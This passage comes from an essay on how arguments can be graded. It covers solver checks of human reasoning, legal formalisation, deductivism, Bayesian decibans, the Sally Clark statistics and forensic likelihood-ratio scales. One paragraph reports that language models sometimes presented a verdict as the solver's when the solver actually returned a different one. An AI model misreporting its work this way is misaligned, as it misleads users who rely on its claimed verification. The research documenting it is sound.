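Even this small example contains a hidden premise. The English sentence places LG34 in the lab, but whoever wrote the formula added that it is a *monitor*, as any sensible reader would assume. The solver cannot detect the addition because its input does not include the English.

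### What happened when a solver checked people's reasoning

The monitor problem comes from P-FOLIO, a collection of short logic puzzles for which people wrote out their reasoning step by step. Each puzzle has premises in English and in first-order logic, a conclusion, and a label for whether the premises make the conclusion true or false. For each step, the writer cited the premises or earlier steps meant to support it. AI researchers can assess a model's reasoning by comparing it with these derivations.

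The steps were only in English, so Ansari and Liza used OpenAI's o3-mini model to translate them, with instructions not to correct any mistakes. Z3 then tested whether each step followed from the support its writer had cited. Of 386 derivations, 202 (52 per cent) passed every check.

The researchers used Z3 to test 1,305 steps of human reasoning and found that 230 did not follow from their cited support. Most of these steps failed because the writer had left out a needed citation, and 191 of them did follow when tested against all the premises of the puzzle. In one puzzle, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer correctly concluded that some German politician sat in both, but cited only the second premise.

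Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand:

| Source of the failure | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasoning | 21 | A premise denies that a song is all of three things: classical, something Max listens to, and from the twelfth century. The writer concludes that it is not from the twelfth century, although the premise says only that at least one of the three is false. |
| Translation by o3-mini | 11 | The puzzle's formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a kind of thing, but the model treated it as the name of one thing, so "Wildfeed is a program" no longer followed. |
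| The dataset's own formulas | 7 | The English says that Bob is a businessman, but the formula says only that he is a business person. |

They also checked the translations of 50 randomly chosen steps that had passed, and judged 46 faithful. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 81 to 97 per cent. Three of the other four translations added something that was not in the English, and the fourth changed the meaning in a way that might have produced a false pass.

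Ordinary language is rarely easier to translate than it is in these puzzles. The premises are short and fully listed, and the model only had to use words that the puzzle's formulas already contained. Even so, the researchers first had to discard more than half of the available puzzles. The dataset's formulas were readable and the label was definite in 763 puzzles, but in 354 of those the formulas did not support the label. The 386 derivations therefore belong to puzzles whose premises had already been translated successfully. Ansari and Liza warn that the 52 per cent figure does not measure how well people reason.

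We cannot infer from the study how a court judgment would fare. Its most useful step, a second test that separated incomplete citations from bad reasoning, requires a complete list of premises. Judges rely on statutes, precedents and a great deal of common knowledge that neither side states. If a step in a judgment failed the first test, nobody could run the second, so a gap that any lawyer would fill without thinking could not be distinguished from a mistake.

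### Contracts and statutes

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. The dataset pairs passages from the agreements with statements, and labels each statement as following from the passage, contradicting it, or neither. The original labels reflected how people would normally interpret a contract. The researchers relabelled a sample, counting a statement as following only if it had to be true whenever the passage was.

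Seventy-one statements that had counted as following from their passages now counted as "neither". The share is uncertain because the paper gives the sample size as 400 in its text and 500 in its table of labels. One passage says that the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It seems to follow that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, but strictly this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the passage doesn't say that it does.

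Two annotators with written definitions and training in formal reasoning applied the strict rule independently and agreed on 81 per cent of the pairs. They disagreed mostly over whether a statement followed or needed a further assumption. Everyone who ran the Riemann proof got the same answer, but here people disagreed, before any solver had started, about which assumptions the words already contained.

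Wang and colleagues then tested five language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right label 63 per cent of the time when it answered directly, and 74.5 per cent when it translated the text into logic and the solver Z3 did the reasoning. It did best, at 83 per cent, when it wrote the formulas and then predicted the solver's conclusion itself. The other four models scored between 42 and 60 per cent with Z3, while always answering "neither" would have scored 48.

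The 83 per cent figure should be read with caution because all five models sometimes presented a verdict as the solver's when Z3, run on the same formulas, returned a different one. The researchers call this *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15 to 52 per cent across the models, although the higher figure falls to 29 per cent when formulas that would not run are excluded. An answer given this way can still be correct, but its logical certificate is worthless, so anyone who wants a certificate has to run the solver.

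In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) looked for a way to check a translation into logic without a correct version written by an expert. They took 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. A language model translated each rule into logic, the formula back into English, and then that English into logic again, with no memory of its earlier work. A solver compared the two formulas. If they differed, the model tried to find and repair the faulty step.

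A separate program checked whether the English version had drifted from the original rule, and it found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift among rules that failed the comparison as among those that passed. But Amrollahi and colleagues say that a match is "necessary but not sufficient" for a faithful translation. If the model mistranslates "may" as "must" in the first step and the next two steps are accurate, the English version will contain "must", the second formula will match the first, and the comparison will miss the error. Kevin Buzzard found the same gap between theorems and their formal statements.

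Other projects build the check into a larger system. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a language model turns statutes and judicial interpretations into conditions and exceptions that a solver can test. Two more copies of a model, acting as prosecutor and defence, pick out the facts and the statutes that might apply, and the solver checks whether the conditions are met. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) similarly limits language models to extracting and translating legal text, and requires an independent check of their output.

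Companies already sell this method. *VERAFI* (2025) describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks as a practical use of it, in which software turns written policies into formal rules. Amazon launched the product in 2025 with a claim of "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which is its own figure for the best case. A company's refund policy is also much easier to translate than a disputed statute, because the company can rewrite any sentence that translates badly.

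### A pass proves more than a failure

In 1967 the American philosopher James Oliver pointed out a difficulty with calling an argument invalid, and Gerald Massey developed the point in the 1970s. An argument is formally valid if it has at least one valid form, so we can prove it valid by finding one. To prove it invalid, we would have to show that it has none. Lampert and Baumgartner note in *The Problem of Validity Proofs* that this is much harder.

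Finding an invalid form isn't enough, because valid arguments have those too. Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, repeats Oliver's example:

1. If something is red, everything is red.
2. Everything is red.
3. So something is red.

This argument is valid, because line 3 follows from line 2 alone. Replacing whole sentences with letters hides that connection and gives the argument the form "if P then Q; Q; so P", which is a textbook fallacy.

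The valid form may also be one that nobody has discovered yet. "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" is obviously a good inference, but logicians had no convincing way to show this in the standard logic of the time. In the late 1960s Donald Davidson proposed reading the premise as a claim about an event: there was an event that was a walk, John took it, and it was by the river. Dropping the last part gives the conclusion. A solver checking an earlier translation would have rejected the inference.

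Massey concluded that the only sure way to prove an argument invalid is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion false. This works for the argument that crocodiles are mammals, whose conclusion is known to be false, but it does not help with most important arguments, because people disagree about whether their conclusions are true.

Thomas McKay replied that we can have good grounds for judging an argument invalid without proving that it is. If the form we tested includes every detail likely to matter, the form's invalidity is strong evidence that the argument is invalid too, although somebody may later notice a detail we missed. Finocchiaro adds that we can compare the argument with one that is plainly bad, as critics of the statistics in the Clark case do with the DNA example. The comparison is convincing, but it is an argument from analogy, so it supports the verdict but doesn't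 guarantee it.

Ermanno Bencivenga questioned the other half of the contrast, that validity is easy to prove. "Sam and Sue are doctors, so Sue is a doctor" is valid because the premise means that Sam is a doctor and Sue is a doctor. "Tom and Dick weigh 200 kilograms" has the same grammar, but we can't conclude from it that Dick weighs 200 kilograms. Only someone who understands the sentences can tell which translation is right. Finocchiaro therefore thinks the asymmetry disappears, since verdicts of validity and invalidity both rest on informal judgement.

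He is right that both depend on judgement, but they need not be equally reliable. In the P-FOLIO study, 46 of the 50 passing steps that Ansari and Liza examined had faithful translations. They traced only 21 of the 230 failures to bad reasoning. With tidy premises, then, a pass was good evidence that a step was sound, while a failure was mostly a reason to check the step again. A grader who gave full marks for a pass and none for a failure would have given many good steps no marks.

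### Any argument can be made valid

A more serious problem for deductivism is that adding a premise can make any argument valid, so validity gained this way doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. "The moon is full, so the tenant owes a month's rent" is a terrible argument, but it becomes valid once we add the premise "If the moon is full, the tenant owes a month's rent." Massey called this move the "enthymematic ploy", after *enthymeme*, the traditional name for an argument with an unstated premise.

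Deductivists reply that the added premise is absurd, and that the method is meant to expose such premises. They also have rules about what an analyst may add. One is the *principle of charity*, under which the analyst should make the argument as credible as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this often means adding the weakest premise that connects the stated premises to the conclusion.

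Reading an argument charitably requires judging what the speaker was trying to do. In *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument*, Govier describes someone who says that rain makes the streets wet, points out that they are soaked, and guesses that it has rained. As it stands, the argument has the fallacious form "if P then Q; Q; so P", and a solver would reject it. But the speaker may mean that rain is the best explanation for the wet streets, which is sensible. An analyst who adds the premise "nothing else would have made them this wet" makes the argument valid, so the solver's verdict depends on how charitably the analyst read it.

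Govier concluded in the 1980s that evaluating arguments is an art, and that no strict rules could tell a machine how to interpret them. She has since written that the second claim now feels overconfident. Language models do produce usable translations without anyone having first written down the rules. But a model still makes a judgement when it interprets an argument charitably, and the solver checks only the logic of the resulting translation.

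The rule about the weakest premise can produce a premise that adds nothing to the argument. The weakest premise that makes the heart-drug argument valid is that if the extra beats predict death and the drugs suppress them, then giving the drugs will probably save lives. Anyone who doubted the original step will doubt this premise for the same reasons and to the same degree.

A general premise is more useful, because people can test it on other cases. For example, doctors in 1987 could have thought of treatments for which "removing a risk factor always reduces the risk" was false. A deductivist would then revise the premise: removing a risk factor reduces the risk, unless the factor is only a symptom or the treatment does harm of its own. To be valid again, the argument must also state that neither exception applies to encainide and flecainide, which is the claim that the trial later refuted.

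This is deductivism at its best. Translating the argument into formal logic would have shown the doctors which premise to question before any deaths had been counted. To judge how doubtful that premise was, they would still have needed to know how often such drugs do harm and how good the existing studies were, which a solver cannot determine.

Adding premises to make arguments valid also leaves the grade no differences to measure. The repaired heart-drug argument and Kelvin's argument are both valid, and the argument against Sally Clark is too if someone adds the prosecutor's fallacy as a premise. These arguments still differ greatly in quality, but only because their premises do. "Valid" means the same in every field, as a common scale requires, but it cannot rank arguments that are all valid. A deductivist who wants to rank them must grade their premises, and logic offers no scale for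 that.

### "No vehicles in the park"

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area where it is uncertain whether they apply. He later called this feature of legal rules their *open texture*.

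The rule is easy to translate:

∀x (Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) → Forbidden(x))

The symbol ∧ means "and". If a child brings a toy car into the park, the solver needs a truth value for Vehicle(toy car). The rule doesn't specify whether a toy car is a vehicle, so the answer can't be deduced from it. A translator could define a vehicle, for instance, as anything with wheels and an engine, but that would add to the law and raise new questions about electric wheelchairs.

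Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that even the core is less settled than it looks. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. To decide, we have to ask what the rule is for. Contracts raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues observe that people understand a contract not to require anything illegal, even if it never says so, but that this condition has to be written explicitly into a solver's input.

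Defenders of translation can reasonably answer Hart by leaving the uncertain term undefined. The solver will then report that the toy car is neither forbidden nor allowed, which is correct because the text alone does not decide the case. Wang and colleagues propose having the solver also find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would produce a definite verdict. A lawyer would then decide which of these assumptions to accept, such as "a toy car is a vehicle". Once a court has ruled on toy cars, its decision can go into the formal rules, as judicial interpretations do in *Which Changes Matter?*.

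This would save lawyers a lot of reading, and it might stop them from relying on assumptions they hadn't noticed. Fuller's truck is a harder case, because the solver would return a definite verdict and nobody would be prompted to question it. Even in Hart's cases, the list only gives the lawyer points to argue about. A judge who rules that a bicycle is a vehicle will give reasons, such as the danger to pedestrians, the purpose of the rule, or the way earlier courts read similar words. These reasons can be good or bad, but they don't guarantee the ruling, and they are the part an appeal court would need to assess.

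## The view that strength of support is a probability

A solver can't grade a judge's reasons for ruling that a bicycle is a vehicle, because those reasons don't guarantee the ruling. Bayesians think we can grade such reasons using probability theory. In their view, an argument is strong to the extent that its premises, if true, make its conclusion probable.

If an argument is valid and its premises are consistent, the probability of its conclusion given its premises is 1. If the premises rule the conclusion out, it is 0. Most arguments in law, medicine and science fall between the two, so validity is the top of a scale that also covers weaker support. New information that is consistent with the premises can lower a probability that is between 0 and 1 but not a probability of 1, which is why ordinary arguments, unlike valid ones, are defeasible.

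The rules of probability are also the same for every subject. A probability of 0.9 means odds of nine to one whether the conclusion is about a tenant or a tumour. If Bayesians are right, we can measure evidence in every field in the same unit.

### Weighing evidence in decibans

The probability of a conclusion depends partly on the new evidence and partly on how probable the conclusion was already. Bayes' rule separates the two most clearly when we write it in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

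odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90 per cent of people with a disease and 9 per cent of people without it. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 10. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 50 to 91 per cent. Where only one patient in a hundred has it, the same result raises the probability from 1 to about 9 per cent. The evidence is equally strong in both clinics, although the conclusion that the patient has the disease is much more probable in the first.

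Alan Turing used this ratio in 1941 to break codes at Bletchley Park. The codebreakers had to combine many small clues, and they used logarithms because adding is easier than multiplying. Turing's unit, the *deciban*, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, a ratio of 10 is 10, and a ratio of 100 is 20. Evidence against the hypothesis has a negative value. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing, says in *Weight of Evidence* that a deciban is about the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive.

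Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number is four-fifths as likely from the loaded die, so it subtracts about 1. Twelve throws with five sixes therefore give about 8 decibans, which multiplies the odds of loading by nearly 7.

Good also argued that this is the only reasonable measure. He assumed that the weight of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and that the final probability depends only on this weight and the initial probability. It follows that the weight must rise and fall with the likelihood ratio. For weights to add up as well, they must be logarithms of that ratio. A simpler measure, the rise in the hypothesis's probability, gives strange results. A rise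 from a half to three-quarters takes about 5 decibans, but an equal rise from three-quarters to certainty would take infinitely many.

Turing proved that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. If the die is fair, each throw lowers the weight of evidence for loading by about 0.3 decibans on average. An unlucky run can still mislead, but over many throws the evidence will tend to favour the truth, provided that one of the two hypotheses is correct. I. J. Good expected that juries, detectives and doctors would eventually express their judgements as weights of evidence.

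### The Clark evidence, recalculated

At Sally Clark's trial the jury heard how rare two cot deaths are, but not how rare two murders are. A likelihood ratio requires both. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, made the comparison while Clark was still in prison, and Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, later criticised her figures and those of the statistician Philip Dawid. Sesardic, a philosopher, splits the comparison into three ratios:

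1. the chance that a baby dies of cot death, divided by the chance that someone murders it;
2. the chance of a second cot death after a first, divided by the chance of a second murder after a first;
3. the probability of the medical evidence if both babies died of cot death, divided by its probability if both were murdered.

Multiplying the three gives the odds of two cot deaths against two murders.

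For the first ratio, Joyce used the chance of cot death for all families, 1 in 1,303. She assumed that mothers kill at most 30 of the 650,000 babies born each year in England and Wales, or about 1 in 21,700. On these figures, cot death is about 17 times as common as murder. For the second ratio, she used the mathematician Ray Hill's estimate that a cot death is 10 to 22 times as likely as usual in a family that has already had one, and settled on 1 in 100 as the chance of a second cot death. She assumed that double murders are a tenth as common as single ones, which makes the second ratio a tenth. She left out the medical evidence, so her third ratio is 1.

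With these figures, the probability of two cot deaths is 62 per cent. Joyce's published answer is higher, at more than two-thirds, because she rounded the chance of two cot deaths up from 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 100,000. She warned that her answer was not an accurate estimate of the probability that Clark was innocent.

The table converts all three calculations into decibans, with positive numbers favouring cot death. Dawid's figures are as Sesardic reports them.

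| | Joyce | Dawid | Sesardic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First death | +12.2 | +10.3 | +7.5 |
| Second death | −10.0 | +10.3 | −21.6 |
| Medical evidence | 0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Total | +2.2 | +13.6 | −21.1 |
| Probability of two cot deaths | 62% | 96% | 0.8% |

The highest and lowest totals are 35 decibans apart, a factor of about 3,000. All but about 3 of those decibans come from the second death. Dawid treated murder as the prosecution had treated cot death, squaring the chance of one to get the chance of two. He called this dubious, but argued that it was no more dubious for murder than for cot death. Sesardic replied that the cases are quite different, because if a mother kills one baby and doctors blame cot death, the next baby lives with someone who has already killed. He used Joyce's figure of one in ten for the chance of a second murder, but assumed that a first cot death does not make a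 second more likely. He quoted several specialists who held that view, and pointed out that bereaved parents are likely to take extra care.

More data would not easily settle this, because researchers have to know which deaths were natural before they can count how often natural deaths recur. In 1972 the journal *Pediatrics* published a paper about a New York family that had lost five babies, and many doctors took it as evidence that cot death runs in families. The mother, Waneta Hoyt, later confessed to killing all five. She retracted the confession, but a court convicted her in 1995.

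The same problem affects the first ratio. Cot deaths are by definition unexplained, so some of them may be hidden murders, and Sesardic assumed that one in ten is. Counting those deaths as murders hardly changes the number of cot deaths, but it more than doubles the number of murders, because recorded murders are so much rarer.

Sesardic says that two murders are more than 90 per cent probable in all ten scenarios he tried. But he varied only the proportion of hidden murders and the chance of a second cot death, and he never raised that chance above four times the usual rate. The next table starts from his figures and makes one further change in each row. Hill put the chance of a second murder at 0.78 per cent, although Sesardic thinks Hill's data came from an unrepresentative sample.

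| Assumptions, each row keeping the changes above it | Probability of two cot deaths |
|---|---|
| Sesardic's starting figures | 0.8% |
| A first cot death makes a second four times as likely | 3% |
| The chance of a second murder is 0.78%, not 10% | 28% |
| The chance of a second cot death is 1 in 100 | 59% |
| No cot deaths are hidden murders | 81% |

Kevin Korb, who also reviewed the case from a Bayesian perspective, advised against taking his exact probabilities too seriously. None of the numbers in these tables should count as a verdict on Clark. But they show how badly the original argument failed, since even Sesardic's probability is more than half a million times as large as 1 in 73 million. They also show where the disagreement lies, which the courtroom argument did not. To narrow the range, it would be best to study second deaths in the same family before refining the other figures.

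### When an appeal to ignorance is a good argument

Logic textbooks class the appeal to ignorance as a fallacy, as in "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". Yet "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same form and can be quite a good argument. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, made the same case for circular and slippery-slope arguments. They think a bad example is bad because of its content, since respectable arguments have the same form.

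*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) sets out the formulas for the drug example. Suppose that the drug is as likely to be toxic as safe before a trial, and that the trial would find side effects in 70 per cent of toxic drugs and wrongly report them in 10 per cent of safe ones.

- If the trial finds side effects, the likelihood ratio for toxicity is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, and the probability that the drug is toxic rises to 87.5 per cent.
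- If it finds none, the likelihood ratio for safety is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the probability that the drug is safe rises to 75 per cent.

The appeal to ignorance is the weaker argument here, but it still has some force. A better trial might detect 99 per cent of toxic drugs, with the same rate of false alarms. Finding no side effects would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, and the drug would be almost 99 per cent likely to be safe. The argument's strength would rise from about 5 decibans to nearly 20 with no change in its wording.

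The argument about ghosts fails this test. If ghosts exist, nobody can have proved that they don't. If they don't exist, it is still very unlikely that anyone has proved it, because nobody knows how to test for ghosts. The likelihood ratio is therefore barely above 1, so the argument hardly raises the probability that ghosts exist, which was low to begin with.

In one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments, 73 people at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character ought to be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. The difference between positive and negative evidence was much smaller, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27, and the character's earlier opinion made even less difference. All three effects were in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts. But the researchers did not ask participants for the probabilities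 needed to apply the rule, so they could not check whether the ratings matched the values it would give.

A second experiment used arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts. Participants gave an average rating of 6.16 to the argument that a book is in the library because the catalogue does not say it is missing. The researchers attribute this to how complete people expect a record to be. If a colleague hasn't said he will miss the staff picnic, that is weak evidence that he is coming when nobody has replied to the invitation, but strong evidence when everyone has.

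Other theorists say an appeal to ignorance is a fallacy when it breaks the rules of discussion, for instance when a speaker who should give a reason demands a disproof instead. Hahn and colleagues reply that this account presupposes what it should explain. Negative evidence is sometimes an adequate reason, and a speaker who offers an adequate reason hasn't shifted the burden of proof. This is a good reply if the grade is for the argument, but a grade for the speaker's conduct could still take the rules into account.

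### "Necessary" and "plausible" conclusions

Some psychologists think people use different scales to judge whether a conclusion is necessary and whether it is plausible. If validity is the top of a single scale, both judgements should use that scale. In 2001 Lance Rips gave two groups the same arguments and asked one group whether each conclusion was necessary and the other whether it was plausible. Most people in both groups accepted the valid arguments. The "plausible" group also generally accepted invalid but sensible arguments, such as "Car X strikes a wall, so car X slows down", while the "necessary" group did not. Rips argued that the two kinds of judgement would rise and fall together if people used one scale.

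Caren Rotello and Evan Heit found a similar pattern with arguments about animals, such as "cows and mice have property X, so horses have property X":

| Participants judged whether the conclusion was | Accepted valid arguments | Accepted invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 94% | 6% |
| Plausible | 95% | 17% |

The "necessary" group was better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. In the standard statistical model of such judgements, demanding more support before saying yes would not by itself produce that difference. Rotello and Heit concluded that people assess validity and strength of support separately.

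Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, explain the same pattern with one scale. They suggest that the chance of accepting a conclusion is its probability raised to a power that differs from word to word. Because 1 raised to any power is 1, the choice of word makes no difference to an argument with maximum support, but it can make a large difference to one with moderate support.

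They tested this on 485 native English speakers by changing only one word in the conclusion, as in "it is plausible that horses have enzyme X". Participants accepted 82 per cent of the invalid arguments with "plausible" and 41 per cent with "necessary". For valid arguments the gap was much smaller, at 94 and 82 per cent. Under their fitted model, if half of people accept a conclusion stated without such a word, about 85 per cent will call it plausible and 38 per cent necessary, leaving aside random responses.

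The model predicted acceptance rates about as well as one half of the data predicted the other half, so there was little left for a second process to explain. Lassiter and Goodman say that this does not rule out a second process, but it does mean that the earlier results do not prove there is one. However, people rejected 18 per cent of valid arguments when the word was "necessary", which does not fit easily with the idea that validity is the top of the scale.

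This experiment matters for the design of marking schemes whichever theory is right. The same invalid arguments were twice as likely to pass when the word in the conclusion was "plausible", so two panels could seem to have different standards when only their instructions differed.

### From numbers to words in court

Forensic scientists have gone further than most professions in adopting the likelihood ratio. An expert who compares a shoe with a footprint can say how much better the print fits the suspect's shoe than somebody else's, but not how probable it is that the suspect left it, because that also depends on the alibi, the motive and the other evidence. For this reason, *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* criticises laboratories that still report conclusions such as "probable identification". It lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network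 of Forensic Science Institutes among the supporters of likelihood ratios.

Many experts report the ratio in words. The European network published this scale in 2015, and the standards for Britain and Ireland are similar:

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Support for one proposition over the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 3 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | 10 to 20 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | 20 to 30 | Moderately strong |
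| 1,000 to 10,000 | 30 to 40 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 40 to 60 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Over 60 | Extremely strong |

This is already a kind of common scale, since "strong support" means the same range of likelihood ratios for glass, fibres and handwriting. But the ratios are hard to estimate. In the murder case *R v T*, a footwear examiner estimated that one shoe in five had the same sole pattern as the print, that one in ten was the right size, and that the wear would rule out half of the rest. Multiplying 5, 10 and 2 gives a likelihood ratio of 100, and he told the jury that the print gave moderate support to the prosecution's case. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2010. The judges accepted such calculations for DNA, where the data are good, but thought the figures for shoes too uncertain. They also objected that the jury had not learned how he reached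 his opinion.

English judges had already been wary of Bayes' rule itself. In *R v Adams*, a rape case from the 1990s, a defence statistician showed jurors how to combine the DNA match with the other evidence by putting a number on each item. The Court of Appeal said that jurors should weigh evidence with common sense and their knowledge of the world, and that a formula would distract them.

Ordinary people can also misread the verbal scale. The psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues gave 404 people a summary of a burglary trial with expert evidence of low or high strength. When the evidence was weak, some people counted it in the defendant's favour, although the expert meant it to favour the prosecution slightly. In everyday speech, saying there is "weak support" for a claim is often a polite way of doubting it. When the expert used numbers, people changed their beliefs more nearly as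 the expert intended and were least likely to make this mistake. The judges' preference for words over numbers may therefore make the evidence harder for jurors to understand.

### Disputed starting points and overlapping clues

A common objection to Bayesian methods is that people start from different probabilities. Good gives a legal example. The initial probability of guilt is far smaller if we regard the accused as a random person in the world than if we know that he lives in the town where the crime took place. For a town of 10,000 people, the difference is about 59 decibans, almost enough to cancel the strongest evidence on the forensic scale.

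The usual reply is to grade only the likelihood ratio and let each audience supply its own starting point. This works well for the medical test, whose ratio of 10 is the same in both clinics. But a likelihood ratio can also depend on the comparison group, or *reference class*. The footwear examiner's figure of one in five came from shoes that forensic laboratories had examined, but the pattern was much rarer among all shoes sold in Britain. Dawid used families like the Clarks to estimate the chance of cot death but the whole population to estimate the chance of murder, even though murder is also less likely in families like theirs. Sesardic couldn't find murder figures for such families, so he used the whole population for both.

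Another objection is that decibans add up only if the clues are independent under each hypothesis. Two witnesses who each provide 10 decibans provide 20 together if they saw the event separately, but only 10 if the second is repeating what the first told her. In the Clark case, according to The National Archives, the prosecution pointed out that both babies were found at about half past nine in the evening, shortly after a feed. In a family with a regular bedtime, the hour and the feed are hardly independent.

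Bayesians calculate the weight of two clues together by adding the weight of the first to the weight of the second *given the first*, so a witness who only repeats what another witness told her adds nothing. An assessor using this formula knows to ask how much the second clue adds to the first, but the answer still depends on knowing whether the witnesses had spoken to each other.

### Explanations that nobody listed

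A likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis with a stated alternative, so a high ratio is of little use if both are false. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* notes that the prosecution's and the defence's propositions usually exclude each other but need not cover every possibility. In a Dutch murder case, the prosecution said that a man had killed his wife, and he said that a robber had killed her. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* points out that something else might have happened, a possibility not explicitly discussed at the court's first hearing.

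Leaving out an explanation can change the result a great deal. Joyce said that she was ignoring the possibility that Clark had murdered only one son. On Dawid's figures, two cot deaths are about 116 times as probable as two murders before we consider the medical evidence. But if we allow squaring, the combination of one cot death and one murder is much more probable than two murders, and it can happen in either order. Two cot deaths are then only about five times as probable as *at least one* murder. If the medical evidence again favours murder by five to one, the probability of two cot deaths falls from 96 to about 51 per cent. This calculation still leaves out the infection that Professor Morris thought had killed Harry.

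In Clark's case, people could at least have listed the missing explanations, but Kelvin could not have included radioactivity. A likelihood ratio comparing two ages for the Earth would have been misleading if both calculations had assumed that heat moves only by conduction. A Bayesian can sensibly guard against overconfidence by setting aside some probability for "something else", but nobody can calculate how likely the evidence would be under "something else" without specifying what it is. The grade therefore has to come with a list of the explanations it compares, and a critic can always propose another.

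### The conjunction problem in legal proof

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that legal proof does not follow the rules of probability. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), he considered civil cases, in which the claimant must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than false. Suppose a woman sues a builder after a wall falls down. She must prove that the builder was careless and that the falling wall, rather than an old accident, caused her injury. The two parts are independent, and the evidence makes each 70 per cent probable.

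The woman has proved both parts of her case, so she should win. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so her case is more likely false than true. If the court instead required the whole case to be more than 50 per cent probable, a claimant with many things to prove would need very strong evidence for each. Cohen thought courts don't work this way. He proposed another kind of grading, in which a combined claim is as well supported as its weakest part, so the woman's case is as strong as either half of it.

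Bayesians can reply that the parts of a real case are seldom independent. If evidence of carelessness also makes it more likely that the wall caused the injury, the combined probability could be as high as 0.7. This reduces the problem, but doesn't remove it where the parts are independent.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng has a better reply, which is to compare whole stories. The claimant's story has a probability of 0.49. The builder could say that he was careless but the injury was old (0.21), that he was careful but the wall caused the injury (0.21), or that he was careful and the injury was old (0.09). Her story is more than twice as probable as any of these, so she wins. But a defendant doesn't normally have to choose a story. He can deny that the claimant has proved hers, and the probability that at least one part of it is false is 0.51.

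Probability theory gives a consistent answer to each of these questions, so Cohen's example doesn't refute it as an account of support. But the example does show that people have to decide what they are grading. Grading each step, grading the whole argument and comparing the argument with its best rival can lead to different verdicts on the same evidence.

### A common unit without agreed numbers

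Decibans are a common unit, but people who share a unit can still disagree about a measurement, just as two people who agree on what a kilogram is can disagree about the weight of a suitcase that neither has weighed. Joyce and Sesardic got results 23 decibans apart, although they used the same rule and largely the same records, and there is no sign that they meant different things by a likelihood ratio.

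How closely assessors agree depends on the data. With a die, everyone can calculate the same ratio. A well-run drug trial or a DNA database also narrows the range of estimates considerably. There were few reliable data on second deaths in one family, and there may be no relevant frequencies to count for many arguments about history or the meaning of a statute. Assessors can still give a number in these cases, but it is their own judgement in a more precise form.

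After the Clark case, the Royal Statistical Society and the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health examined a hypothetical case in which a baby arrives at hospital with a nosebleed after a life-threatening episode, and a sibling has already died of cot death. They reviewed the research and used Bayes' rule to assess whether someone had abused the baby. According to *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*, the answer was much less certain than expert advice had suggested.

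Good thought that probabilities are often better expressed as ranges than as exact numbers. A range would have reflected the uncertainty better than 1 in 73 million did, but ranges make arguments harder to rank. If one argument's strength is between 5 and 30 decibans and another's is between 10 and 20, nobody can say which is stronger without first narrowing the ranges, which requires knowledge of the field.

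## The view that each field has its own standards

Bayesians need specialist knowledge to put numbers on an argument, but they apply the same rule whatever the subject. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought the standards themselves change with the subject. He argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that logicians had taken mathematical proof as their model and wrongly judged all other arguments by it. He took his own model from the law courts, where people have long distinguished between evidence, interpretations of a statute, pleas and verdicts.

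### Six parts of an argument

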